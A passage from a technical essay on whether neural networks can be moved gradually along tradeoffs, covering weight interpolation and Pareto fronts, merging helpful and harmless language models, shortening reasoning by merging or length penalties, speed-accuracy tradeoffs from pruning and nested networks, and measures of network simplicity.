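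Even when the best tradeoffs lie on the line between the two networks, the best t need not equal μ, the weight on the second loss. If H₂d is c times H₁d, the best t is cμ/(1 − μ + cμ). With c = 10 and equally weighted losses, the best point is 91% of the way from the first network to the second.

The line misses the Pareto front by more when the curvatures differ more. If we replace the 10 in both losses with κ, the loss at the midpoint is (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times the Pareto value. That is 1.1 for κ = 2, 3.0 for κ = 10 and 25.5 for κ = 100. Rame and colleagues prove a bound for quadratic rewards that loosens similarly as the curvatures diverge.

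The distance between the two networks has no effect on this ratio. Bringing the minima ten times closer together divides every loss by 100, both on the line and on the front. Starting both networks from the same weights therefore keeps the loss from interpolating small in absolute terms and makes the quadratic approximation more accurate, but it does not put the line on the front.

### Following the front

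An alternative is to bend the path so that it stays on the front. Suppose we are already at the Pareto point for some μ and want to know which way the point moves as μ increases. Differentiating the condition that the gradients cancel gives

((1 − μ)H₁ + μH₂)v = ∇L₁ − ∇L₂

where v is the direction of travel. At (0, 0) in the example, with μ = 0, the solution is v = (10, 0.1). The front leaves the first network almost exactly along the x-axis, while the straight line leaves it at 45 degrees.

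For a network with a million weights, the curvature matrix has a trillion entries. In *Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning*, Ma, Du and Matusik (2020) avoid storing it by solving a sparse linear system with methods that need only the product of the matrix and a vector, which takes little more work than computing a gradient. From one Pareto point, they generate a continuous stretch of the Pareto front around it, and they report that this works for tasks with millions of parameters.

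Of all the methods here, this comes closest to moving a network through its solution set in small steps, and it doesn't need the endpoint in advance. It is strictly local, though, so in the three-layer toy network it would continue past the switching point like any other small-step method. Where the non-zero solution vanishes, the matrix becomes singular and the method has no direction to follow.

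*Pareto Manifold Learning* (2022) instead keeps the line straight and trains the networks at its ends together so that the networks between them are good too. It conjectures that the Pareto front has a linear form in parameter space, and reports that one training run produces a continuous front across several kinds of multi-task problem.

The two quadratics are a counterexample to any general version of that conjecture, since their Pareto path is a curve, but they have no spare parameters. In the two-weight network, the Pareto optimal settings for returning x and 4x fill strips of the plane, which contain many straight lines. The more redundant a network's parameters are, the more likely its Pareto set is to contain a straight line. This is one way a large solution set could make tradeoffs smoother. Finding that line still takes training, because nothing makes two separately trained networks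 end up on it.

### Training too long, and tasks that interfere

Fine-tuning for longer can improve the networks at the ends of the line but make those in the middle worse. Crisostomi studies "task vectors", the differences between fine-tuned weights and the pretrained weights they started from, and argues that they behave like approximate gradients. After a single step of gradient descent, the match is exact, so adding two task vectors to the pretrained weights gives the same result as taking one step on the sum of the two losses. With more steps, each network computes its gradients at its own weights, which are increasingly far from the weights the combined network would have.

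In the quadratic example, suppose both networks start from (1, 0), where each loss is 0.5, and train in very small steps. The first moves along the x-axis towards (0, 0), and the second moves straight up towards (1, 1). Their average improves until each network has gone 2/11 of the way to its own minimum, when the average reaches the Pareto point at (10/11, 1/11). After that, each network keeps getting better at its own task, but their average gets worse at both and ends at the midpoint between the two minima, with a loss of 1.375 on each task. Crisostomi also distinguishes between how proficient a network is at its task and how well it merges with others.

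Rame and colleagues tested for this problem by doubling the length of fine-tuning for news summaries and captions, and their fronts remained good. This is reassuring for ordinary fine-tuning, but doubling a short run is a mild test. The weights of networks trained from scratch on different objectives would be much further apart.

TIES and DARE are two methods for reducing interference between tasks. TIES resolves cases where two task vectors push the same weight in opposite directions, while DARE randomly drops most of the entries in each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) compared both with plain interpolation between language models trained for helpfulness and for harmlessness. On Qwen3.5-9B, the area covered by the resulting front was 0.738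 with TIES, 0.745 with DARE and 0.743 with plain interpolation. If opposing changes to individual weights were the main obstacle, these methods should have helped more.

Many settings on those lines were still poor choices. With plain interpolation, only four of the eleven settings tested on Qwen3-4B, and six on Qwen3.5-9B, were Pareto optimal among those tested. If both losses were convex and each end of the line minimized its own loss, every setting would be Pareto optimal, because each step along the line would improve one loss and worsen the other. Some of the exceptions are probably noise, since neighbouring settings had similar scores, but moving along the line did not reliably improve either objective.

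### Does the line match models trained for each weighting?

Recent tests on language models mostly use low-rank adapters. Training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to a frozen weight matrix W₀. An adapter takes little storage, so it is practical to train one for each of several weightings of the objectives and see how well interpolation reproduces them.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained versions with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness and the remainder on harmlessness. They then averaged the parameters of neighbouring versions and compared the results with models trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 on the helpfulness score and 1.18 on the harm score. The nearest trained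 models, without merging, differed by 1.06 and 2.32. In five of ten comparisons, they could not detect a difference between the merged and directly trained models. At a weight of 0.9, the merged model's helpfulness score was far from that of the directly trained model.

These gaps measure how closely merging reproduces a particular model, not how good the merged model is. A merged model could miss its target but still lie on the same front. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained each model only once, so it is unclear how far apart two runs with identical weightings would have been.

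They average each of the adapters' matrices separately, so the merged change is the product of the averages, not the average of the products. In the two-weight network, averaging (1, 1) and (−1, −1) this way gives a product of zero. Neighbouring adapters are unlikely to differ that much, but merging them still traces a curved path through the full weights, and that curvature may account for some of the gap.

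Karouzos and Aletras average the products, which keeps the path straight. They compare three ways of covering the range between two objectives: interpolating between two separately trained endpoints, training five separate models at different weightings, and their own method, LambdaMix. LambdaMix trains two adapters together and, like *Pareto Manifold Learning*, trains the mixtures between them as well as the endpoints. Each training step picks a preference, say 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, mixes the adapters in those proportions to generate responses, and weights the rewards in the same proportions.

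They score each family of models by the area covered by the score pairs that at least one model in the family matches or beats on both objectives, so a larger area is better.

| Objectives | Model | Interpolated ends | Five separate models | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Qwen3-4B | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.791 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.874 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.855 |
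| Correct maths, follows format | Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.656 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.810 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.796 | 0.830 | 0.890 |
| Keeps wording, hides author's traits | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.386 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.446 |

In six of the eight rows, interpolating between two models covered about as much area as training five separate models. In the other two rows, both with the largest model, it covered clearly less. The comparison slightly favors interpolation, because eleven points on a line can cover more area than five. The published figures for a fourth model, Olmo 3 7B, are hard to reconcile. Helpfulness changes steadily by 2.95 points along the interpolated line, but the five separate models, which should include the two at the ends of that line, differ by at most 0.53.

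The last column shows that, for most of these tasks, neither the interpolated line nor the separately trained models are close to the Pareto front, although the first two columns alone would suggest that the line is. On Qwen3.5-9B with equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while the better of the two separately trained models with that weighting scored 5.04 and 7.75. Joint training fell behind only on the rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, where a version that scaled the rewards differently reached 0.438.

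Part of LambdaMix's lead over the five separate models has nothing to do with steering. Every model LambdaMix produces uses two adapters, while each separate model uses one. Karouzos and Aletras also trained a two-adapter version with both the mixture and the reward weights fixed at one half. It offered hardly any range between the two objectives, but it scored 0.820 on Qwen3.5-9B, enough to account for about 60% of the lead. The extra capacity of a second adapter is a plausible reason. Whatever the reason, the separate models had room to improve on both objectives, so matching them is weak evidence of being on the Pareto front.

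The same experiments show that a line between adapters doesn't automatically offer a tradeoff. When the mixture varied during training but the reward weights stayed equal, helpfulness changed by only 0.12 along the whole line. It changed by 0.14 when the reward weights varied but the mixture stayed fixed, and by 1.93 when both varied together. On the maths task with Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% across LambdaMix's eleven models while the share of formatting instructions followed fell from 98% to 75%, and no model was worse than another on both measures.

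One can also train a model to take the desired balance as an input, so that its weights don't have to change afterwards. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a language model once to adapt to whatever preference the user states. When Karouzos and Aletras adapted this method to their setup, it moved helpfulness on Qwen3.5-9B by only 0.19, while interpolating between two separate models moved it by 0.51.

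Other work also finds that smooth control doesn't guarantee good performance. *MATO* (2026) compared ways of balancing helpfulness against humour. Methods that required training, including one that trains a separate model for each weighting, gave smooth and evenly spread fronts, but their overall scores were generally lower than those of methods that steer an existing model as it writes. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats fine-tuning, adapters and direct changes to a model's internal signals as versions of one kind of weight update, and its formulas closely fit how preference and utility vary with a steering quantity. The close fit makes the effects of steering predictable, but it can't show whether a better combination of preference and utility exists off the steering path.

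Separate training optimizes weighted sums of the objectives, so it misses compromises on the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. An interpolated model could in principle reach one of these compromises and beat every separately trained model near it.

Some pairs of objectives conflict so little that a model doesn't need to be moved between them. Tsoi and Dönmez found that human ratings of helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both qualities at every weighting they tried. Ratings of helpfulness and brevity favoured different responses in 77% of pairs, and training produced a clear tradeoff. On a second dataset, rated by GPT-4, training seemed to set helpfulness against honesty and truthfulness even though the ratings mostly agreed. The trained models had been writing very long, repetitive answers, and when Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the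 repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, compared with gains of about 0.08 from training. Much of the apparent conflict came from how the models generated text or how the scoring model rated repetition, so moving the weights along a line to balance the scores would have been compensating for an artefact.

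## Can a network give up accuracy for speed a little at a time?

Changing a network's weights usually doesn't affect its speed, because the network still performs the same number of operations. To run faster, it could use fewer layers, units or repeated steps, or a language model could write fewer tokens, all of which come in whole numbers.

Researchers can still fill in a curve of speed against accuracy by training many networks that use different amounts of computation. Such a curve shows that intermediate networks exist, but gradually giving up accuracy for speed in one trained network also requires a way to move it along the curve without training a new network for each point.

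### Pricing width, depth and time

To see how far one kind of computation can replace another, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained over a thousand image classifiers with a separate price on each. Every network started with the same oversized architecture of six layers with 48 channels each. (A channel applies one filter all over the image.) The networks are recurrent: they process an image for five time steps, and each layer also receives signals that it and the layer above produced one step earlier. Training minimises

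L = L_task + λ_b·L_breadth + λ_d·L_depth + λ_t·L_time

where the λs are the prices and the scale of L_task is such that guessing scores 1.

Gradient-based training can't reduce a count directly, because a slight change in a weight leaves the number of layers or steps the same. Each cost is therefore a stand-in that varies smoothly. For time, the network makes a prediction at every step and mixes the five predictions using weights w₁ to w₅, which add up to 1. The cost is the average step under these weights, divided by 4:

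L_time = Σ w_t · t/4

Shifting a little weight from step 5 to step 4 slightly lowers the time penalty in the loss. The coefficient λ_t sets the tradeoff between speed and accuracy, because relying on predictions one step later adds λ_t/4 to the loss. When λ_t is 0.1, the extra step is worthwhile only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.025.

To limit breadth, the method ranks the channels in each layer from largest to smallest incoming weights and penalises those weights in proportion to the fourth power of the rank. The penalty on weights into the 48th channel is therefore 16 times that on equally large weights into the 24th. A depth penalty grows in the same way with layer number, so it is 16 times as large for weights in the sixth layer as for equally large weights in the third. Weights in weak channels and late layers tend to shrink first, and connections from every layer to the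 output let the network answer without the late layers. Butkus and colleagues also add noise to each layer's signals, which drowns out faint signals and so makes very small weights less useful.

A faded channel still uses computation, so after training the researchers look for the smallest part of the network that keeps 98% of the full network's above-chance accuracy without retraining. For a ten-category classifier with 88% accuracy, that means an accuracy of at least 86.4%.

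The penalties on breadth and depth each took the values 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Combining them with six penalties on time gave 216 conditions. On CIFAR-10, shallow, wide networks could match the accuracy of deep, narrow ones. Extra time helped small networks most. Raising the time penalty from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy from 88% to 85% when breadth and depth carried no penalty, but from 54% to 38% when both penalties were at their highest.

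Among the networks with at least 70% accuracy, 32 were Pareto optimal in their use of the three resources. They ranged from 7.2 to 39.8 channels per layer, from two to six layers and from 1.1 to 4.9 time steps. Among the networks with at least 85% accuracy, 18 were Pareto optimal. These had at least 21.2 channels per layer and at least three layers, but still ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 time steps.

We learn less about speed from the result for time than from the other two. A network that put half its weight on the first step and half on the fifth would have a "time used" of 3 but would have to run all five steps. Butkus and colleagues acknowledge that the figure measures how much a network relies on later steps, not how much computation it saves by stopping early.

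Butkus and colleagues also trained separate networks for each condition, with several random starting points, so no network moved from one point on the tradeoff to another. The penalties on breadth and depth mostly differ by factors of ten, so there could be jumps between neighbouring conditions. Shallow networks made consistent mistakes that differed from those of deep networks. The researchers think this suggests that depth may change how a network solves the task. If so, a deep network might have to learn a different method to become shallow. Changing the penalty on time had little effect on the pattern of mistakes.

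### Deciding when to stop

A network can also spend different amounts of time on different inputs. In most of their experiments, Butkus and colleagues let a small extra network set the time weights for each image. For the same average time, this gave higher accuracy than using one set of weights for all images. The networks relied more on later steps when something covered part of the image, although they had seen no covered images in training.

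A network that runs in steps can save computation by stopping early. In adaptive computation time, which Graves introduced in 2016, the network outputs a halting value at each step and stops when the sum of these values reaches a threshold just below 1. The measure of computation is N + R, where N is the number of steps and R is 1 minus the sum before the last step. For example, with halting values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network stops at the third step, and the measure is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3.

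Training can lower R smoothly by raising the first two values, but N changes in a jump. If the threshold is 0.99, first values of 0.49 and 0.49 give a cost of 3.02. Raising both to 0.5 makes the network stop at the second step, and the cost drops to 2.5. Across thousands of inputs, though, the average of a whole-number cost such as N can fall almost smoothly, as long as different inputs switch at different points. If one image in a thousand switches from three steps to two, average N falls by only 0.001.

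### One set of weights at several sizes

Nested networks share one set of weights between several model sizes. In MatFormer, a transformer design, each feedforward layer (the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately) contains smaller versions of itself. The smallest version uses the first few hidden units, the next adds more, and so on up to the full layer. Training lowers the loss at several sizes, so the first units have to work well without the rest. Google's Gemma 3n uses this design, and Nvidia's Nemotron Elastic also nests smaller language models inside a larger one.

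This makes it possible to change a model's speed without changing its weights. Suppose a model has 36 blocks and each feedforward layer can run at full or half width. Switching the layers to half width one at a time gives 37 speeds, and each switch removes 1/72 of the feedforward computation, or about 1.4%.

Training determines whether accuracy also falls in small steps. The order of hidden units in an ordinary network is arbitrary, so keeping the first half of a layer is like keeping a random half. Nested networks are good evidence that weights suited to a range of speeds exist, but only training that targets several sizes steers the network toward them.

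### Pruning until something breaks

Pruning takes an ordinary trained network and removes weights, channels or layers, typically in several rounds with some retraining after each.

How many units a network can lose before its accuracy drops sharply depends on how much the units duplicate each other. Suppose 100 hidden units estimate the same quantity with independent errors, and the network averages their estimates. If one unit has a squared error of 1, the average of k units has a squared error of 1/k. Removing the first 50 units raises the error only from 0.01 to 0.02, but going from ten units to one raises it from 0.1 to 1.

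Depth can make accuracy fall more steeply, because losses in one layer compound in the next. If pruning leaves each layer passing on 99% of the useful signal, 20 layers pass on 82% of it. At 95% per layer they pass on 36%, and at 90% only 12%. Accuracy may therefore hold up for many rounds of pruning and then collapse, even if every round removes the same number of units. Retraining between rounds can postpone the collapse by letting the remaining units compensate for the removed ones, as long as the smaller network has enough capacity.

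Butkus and colleagues deliberately stopped pruning at 98% of above-chance accuracy, before any collapse. Their pruning was also easier than usual because penalties during training had already pushed weights into fewer channels and layers.

### Shorter answers from the same network

Language models offer a way around the whole-number problem. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the total computation depends mostly on the length of the answer, which depends on the weights. The average length over many answers can change by any amount. Interpolating between a model that reasons at length and one that answers briefly might therefore shorten the answers gradually, without removing anything from the network.

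The simplest version is to average the two models' weights. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes this as an effective way to save tokens. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) summarises the result as better token efficiency than the long-reasoning model with minimal loss of performance. But a single average gives only one tradeoff between speed and accuracy, and the same method can produce very different results in other models.

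In *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) merged Qwen2.5 models, which answer briefly, with versions of the same models that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They did this at four model sizes. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with average tokens per answer in brackets.

| Parameters | Short-answer model | Average of the two | Long-reasoning model |
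|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 36.2% (411) | 12.2% (3,891) | 69.6% (4,510) |
| 7 billion | 52.2% (526) | 78.2% (1,417) | 87.4% (2,826) |
| 14 billion | 47.2% (523) | 88.2% (2,925) | 89.0% (2,314) |
| 32 billion | 55.4% (497) | 89.2% (2,656) | 89.2% (2,622) |

Only the 7-billion-parameter average was a compromise, with accuracy and answer length both well between those of its parents. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average was less accurate than either parent. On GSM8K it scored 26.6%, while both parents scored about 76%, and its answers were longer than theirs. At 14 billion, the average was slightly less accurate than the long-reasoning model and also slower, because it wrote longer answers.

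Averaging two models derived from the same base model doesn't always produce a usable one. Wu, Yao and colleagues also averaged two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5-32B. Each scored about 96% on GSM8K, but the averaged model scored 47.7%. They attribute the drop to differences in how the two learned to reason, one by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and the other by reinforcement learning.

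A more careful merging method, TIES, did better at 7 billion parameters. It cut answer length by 53% while average accuracy over six maths tests stayed at about 55%. The limit on answer length may explain part of this success. The long-reasoning model could write at most about 10,000 tokens and averaged 8,675 on the AIME 2024 competition, so many of its answers were probably cut off. A model that writes less could score higher just by finishing more of its answers. Training the long-reasoning model to prefer shorter answers raised its accuracy on that competition from 23.3% to 40.0%, which fits this explanation.

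Wu, Yao and colleagues also varied the weight on the long-reasoning model, and found that accuracy and answer length both rose as the weight increased. A change of 0.1 in the weight moved the overall score by about 0.5 to 1 points. This is encouraging, because small steps with small effects are what a gradual tradeoff would look like, though the researchers describe the sensitivity as troublesome. The tradeoff was much worse for the larger models. One setting shortened answers by 58.6% but lost 7.2 points on MATH-500 and 30 points on AIME 2024, which is nine of its 30 questions.

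### Along the whole line

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, tested several weighted averages of the parameters of two versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Thinking version reasons first. By their measure of similarity, the two are closer to each other than either is to the pretrained model. In the table, λ is the share of the Thinking version. AIME 2025 is a maths competition, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. The last column gives the share of AIME answers that contain the marker the Thinking version uses to end its reasoning.

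| λ | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | IFEval accuracy | IFEval tokens | Answers with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% | 1,174 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% | 4,933 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% | 6,492 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% | 2,932 | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% | 1,445 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% | 1,556 | 99.9% |
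| 1 | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% | 2,091 | 99.9% |

On AIME, the first step away from the Thinking version, to λ = 0.8, shortens answers by 23% with no loss of accuracy. Moving from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers accuracy by about 2 points for every 1,000 tokens saved, and moving from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers it by nearly 6 points per 1,000. Below 0.5, accuracy keeps falling while the answers get longer. Of the seven models, only those at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 are Pareto optimal, which excludes the Instruct version even though it is intended to be brief.

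On IFEval, a barrier separates the Instruct version from the model at λ = 0.6. Both score above 83% with fewer than 1,500 tokens, but along the line between them, accuracy falls below 70% and answers grow to more than 6,000 tokens.

Wu, Yang and colleagues describe three stages as the interpolation weight increases. Answers first lengthen without explicit reasoning, then explicit reasoning appears abruptly between 0.4 and 0.6, and then answers lengthen further with little gain. The researchers also describe interpolation as giving smooth control over how much a model reasons, but this is hard to reconcile with the share of answers with explicit reasoning rising from 1.4% to 100% between those two weights.

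The share rises steeply but continuously, because these models choose each token at random, with probabilities that vary continuously with the weights. A linear increase in the log odds of writing the marker as λ grows is enough to produce the steep rise. On that assumption, the shares at 0.4 and 0.5 predict shares at 0.6 of 99.4% on AIME, 99.7% on IFEval and 98.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The measured shares were 100%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The same calculation gives about 13% on AIME at a λ of 0.45, so intermediate mixtures are probably available, but only within a narrow range of λ.

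The marker is also an imperfect sign of reasoning. In one published example, the model at λ = 0.4 reasoned at length, much as the Thinking version did, but ended its reasoning with a marker meant for calling tools, so the answer would count as containing no explicit reasoning. If this happened often, part of the apparent switch in behaviour could be just a change in which marker the model used. That would help explain why answers at 0.4 are so long when hardly any contain the expected marker. It could also explain some of the poor IFEval scores, since a program that couldn't find the end of the reasoning would check all of it against the instructions.

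### A larger model slides more smoothly

The best evidence for a gradual tradeoff comes from the same experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters. Between λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.4, AIME accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.6% while answers shortened from 17,703 tokens to 7,747. Accuracy fell by an average of about 1.7 points for every 1,000 tokens saved and never collapsed, although it was lower at λ = 0.55 than at 0.5. Seven of the eleven models on the line were Pareto optimal among those tested.

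The marker still appeared abruptly, rising from 1.5% of AIME answers at 0.55 to 48.1% at 0.6, but average length hardly changed at that point. Explicit reasoning and long reasoning evidently differ. IFEval accuracy still dipped in the middle, to 78.8%, compared with 83.4% for the Instruct version and 87.2% for the Thinking version.

Size may not explain the smoother path, because the two models also differ in architecture, and Wu, Yao and colleagues found no steady improvement with size in their tests. Interpolation also needs a trained model at each end. *ThinkSwitch* (2026), which uses interpolation to carry newly learned skills into a reasoning model, notes that its method works only for model families with compatible reasoning and non-reasoning versions.

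### Bending the path

A single λ moves every layer by the same proportion. Wu, Yang and colleagues instead moved only some of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, at λ = 0.8, and left the rest as they were in the Instruct version. Moving the last 24 gave 69.5% on AIME with 13,159 tokens, close to the result of moving all the layers at λ = 0.6. Moving only the first 12 gave 42.5% with 32,151 tokens, which was less accurate than either original model and used more tokens than both. Moving some layers towards a better model can therefore make a model slower and less accurate.

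The type of layer also matters. Leaving the feedforward layers unmoved cut the share of answers with the reasoning marker from 99.95% to 0.68%. Leaving the attention layers unmoved kept the marker in nearly all answers but lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%.

Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, gives a theoretical reason for treating layers differently. On a line between two models, with α as the share of the second, the outputs differ from a straight mixture of the two models' outputs by at most

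½α(1 − α) · |δ|² · H

where |δ| is the distance between the two sets of weights and H is the greatest curvature of the outputs along the line. The two-weight network reaches this limit exactly. With an input of 1, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) takes the output from 1 to 4. At the midpoint the output is 2.25, a straight mixture would give 2.5, and the formula gives 0.25.

Yet every network on that line was Pareto optimal for the tasks of returning x and 4x. Outputs can therefore curve without the tradeoff being bad, and an upper limit on that curving doesn't show how much it happens in a real model. The limit can still suggest where to be careful. Xia estimates the curvature in each layer and stays closer to the short-answer model where curvature and distance are large, which is mostly in the early layers.

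Xia merged the 1.5-billion-parameter pair for which plain averaging had failed badly. The merged model scored an average of 47.3% on six maths tests, with 411 tokens per answer. The long-reasoning model averaged 41.0% with 5,671 tokens, and the short-answer model 25.3% with 643. If these figures are comparable, the merged model was more accurate than both parents and used fewer tokens, so switching to it from either one would involve no tradeoff. But Xia took the comparison figures from another paper, and differences in testing may explain part of the gap.

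Other researchers have also looked beyond the single line. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) gives each layer its own coefficient. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Merging Enables Efficient Reasoning Models* searches for merges that trade accuracy against length, on the grounds that fixed settings are brittle and force poor compromises. *QA-Merging* (2026) aims for a merged model that reasons at length only on questions that need it. If the model switches from long to short reasoning at different points for different questions, average length can fall gradually even when each answer is either long or short.

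### Charging for length during training

Training with a penalty on length moves a single model towards shorter answers without needing a short-answer model to aim at. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* gives a formula for such a penalty. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and each answer of length len gets

r = 0.5 − (len − min)/(max − min)

where min and max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Correct answers receive r, and wrong answers receive r or zero, whichever is lower. Training adds this to the ordinary reward for correctness, multiplied by a fixed weight. Correct answers of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens would receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

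The penalty per extra token grows as the answers become closer in length. Correct answers of 2,000, 2,010 and 2,020 tokens would also receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so each extra token lowers the reward by 1/20 of a point, compared with 1/4,000 in the first group. Training therefore would not settle at a stated exchange rate between accuracy and length, even if the model traded one for the other perfectly smoothly.

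The order of training matters too, and in two projects the model learned to solve problems at length before it learned to solve them quickly. The Kimi team found that the length penalty could slow early learning, so they trained without it first and then applied it at a constant strength. To produce a short-answer model, they chose the version with the best balance of accuracy and length, then trained it further with the penalty and a much lower limit on length. *Learning When to Think* (2025) first stabilises a model's use of two modes, with and without reasoning, then trains for accuracy, which makes the answers too long, and finally rewards brevity.

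## Do networks become simpler gradually, or by switching algorithm?

Training can penalize the use of tokens or hidden units because they are easy to count, but there is no agreed way to measure simplicity. Whether a network can become simpler in small steps depends partly on the measure used, and also on whether the network runs a single indivisible algorithm or a collection of small ones.

### What counts as simpler

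The size of the weights is the easiest measure of simplicity to compute and probably the crudest, since rescaling the weights can change it greatly without changing what the network computes. Another measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of what a network computes. For example, in addition modulo 53, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. A table of answers to all 53² = 2,809 possible questions takes up about 16,000 bits, but the rule fits in one line of code. No program can find the shortest description in every case, so researchers use substitutes.

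One substitute for description length is the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how precisely the weights need to be set. Another is circuit size, the number of elementary operations in a computation. A short program that runs for a long time can need a large circuit. For example, a loop that repeats a million times takes one line to write, but its circuit may need a million copies of the loop's contents. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) argues that, except on tasks that require such programs, finding the smallest circuit that fits the data works about as well as finding the shortest program.

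The same change can simplify a network by different amounts under these measures. Suppose a linear network has 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, so running it takes 200r multiplications. If none of the hidden units is redundant, theory gives λ = r(200 − r)/2. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ for trained networks of this kind and found a curve of nearly the same shape.

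| Hidden units r | Multiplications | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 950 |

Going from 100 units to 50 halves the computation but lowers λ by only 25%. Removing one unit saves 200 multiplications whether there were 100 units or ten, but it lowers λ by 0.5 in the first case and by 90.5 in the second. Computation and λ are therefore different measures of simplicity, and the accuracy lost per unit of simplicity gained could be steady by one and vary enormously by the other.

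λ can also rank networks in an unexpected order. In a footnote, Lakkapragada mentions an experiment on fitting sine waves, in which a wide ReLU network meant to memorise the data had a lower λ than a small model built out of sine waves. Lakkapragada's explanation is that the wide network had so much redundancy that its weights needed little precision. The footnote gives no figures, but it suggests caution in using λ to compare networks with different architectures.

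### Dropping circuits one at a time

The argument for gradual change assumes that a network's accuracy comes from many separate circuits, which are groups of weights that each do one identifiable job, such as recognising a shape. Each circuit adds some complexity and removes some loss. If these contributions add up and each unit of complexity carries a penalty w, a circuit is worth keeping only if its efficiency, the loss it removes per unit of complexity, is greater than w. As w rises, circuits drop out one by one, starting with the least efficient.

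An efficient circuit can be large. In addition modulo 53, suppose memorising one answer takes 6 bits and a circuit for the general rule takes 600. The general circuit is a hundred times as large, but it yields 4.7 answers per bit, compared with 0.17 for memorisation. A rising penalty on complexity would remove the memorised answers long before the general circuit. Training might still find the memorised answers first, because each is much smaller.

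The essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that gradient descent favours small pieces, because training follows whatever lowers the loss soonest. It should therefore tend to build combinations of shallow circuits, even when a simpler algorithm exists that can't be learned in parts. Suppose each parameter of a circuit has a one in four chance of being right in a random guess. Finding two circuits with ten parameters each, which help independently, takes about two million guesses. Finding one algorithm with 15 parameters, which helps only when complete, takes about a billion, roughly 500 times as many, even though it has fewer parameters in total.

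In one of the experiments behind the essay, researchers trained a small network on images that each contained a handwritten digit and a background pattern. Either was enough to identify the image's label, and the network learned to use both at similar rates. The researchers then moved its weights in a direction that preserved the digit circuit and disabled the pattern circuit. They expected the loss to stay flat because the digit alone was enough, but it rose noticeably.

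The essay shows why with a calculation. Suppose each of two circuits recognises 90% of images with certainty and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and whether one circuit has to guess is independent of whether the other does. A network with both circuits then guesses on only 1% of images.

| Working circuits | Share of images guessed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 0.023 |
| One | 10% | 0.23 |
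| None | 100% | 2.3 |

Removing one circuit raises the loss by 0.21, and removing the other as well raises it by another 2.07. A circuit's efficiency therefore depends on which other circuits are present. This kind of overlap favors a gradual tradeoff, because the first removals raise the loss least. Circuits that work only in combination, like the earlier hundred units that were useless individually, make a gradual tradeoff harder.

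Further from the trained weights, the researchers found what they call "sloped canyons". Along the floor of each canyon, one circuit fades out while the other keeps working, and the loss rises gradually. Moving sideways from the floor raises the loss further. This is quite close to sliding a network through parameter space, because the network continuously loses part of its algorithm and becomes less accurate. But it saves no computation until the circuit has faded completely and someone deletes it.

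The circuits are also not entirely separate. When the researchers watched another small network learn modular addition, circuits often formed in pairs or triples. The essay notes that this would be unlikely if training found each one independently.

### A nearly convex set of functions

Jacot's argument for gradual change doesn't require a network to divide neatly into circuits. It concerns the cost of approximating a function. Let C(f, ε) be the smallest number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that computes f with a typical error of at most ε. Now consider all functions for which

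C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ)

at every ε. The rate γ describes how quickly accuracy becomes expensive. With γ = 3, halving the error allows eight times as many gates.

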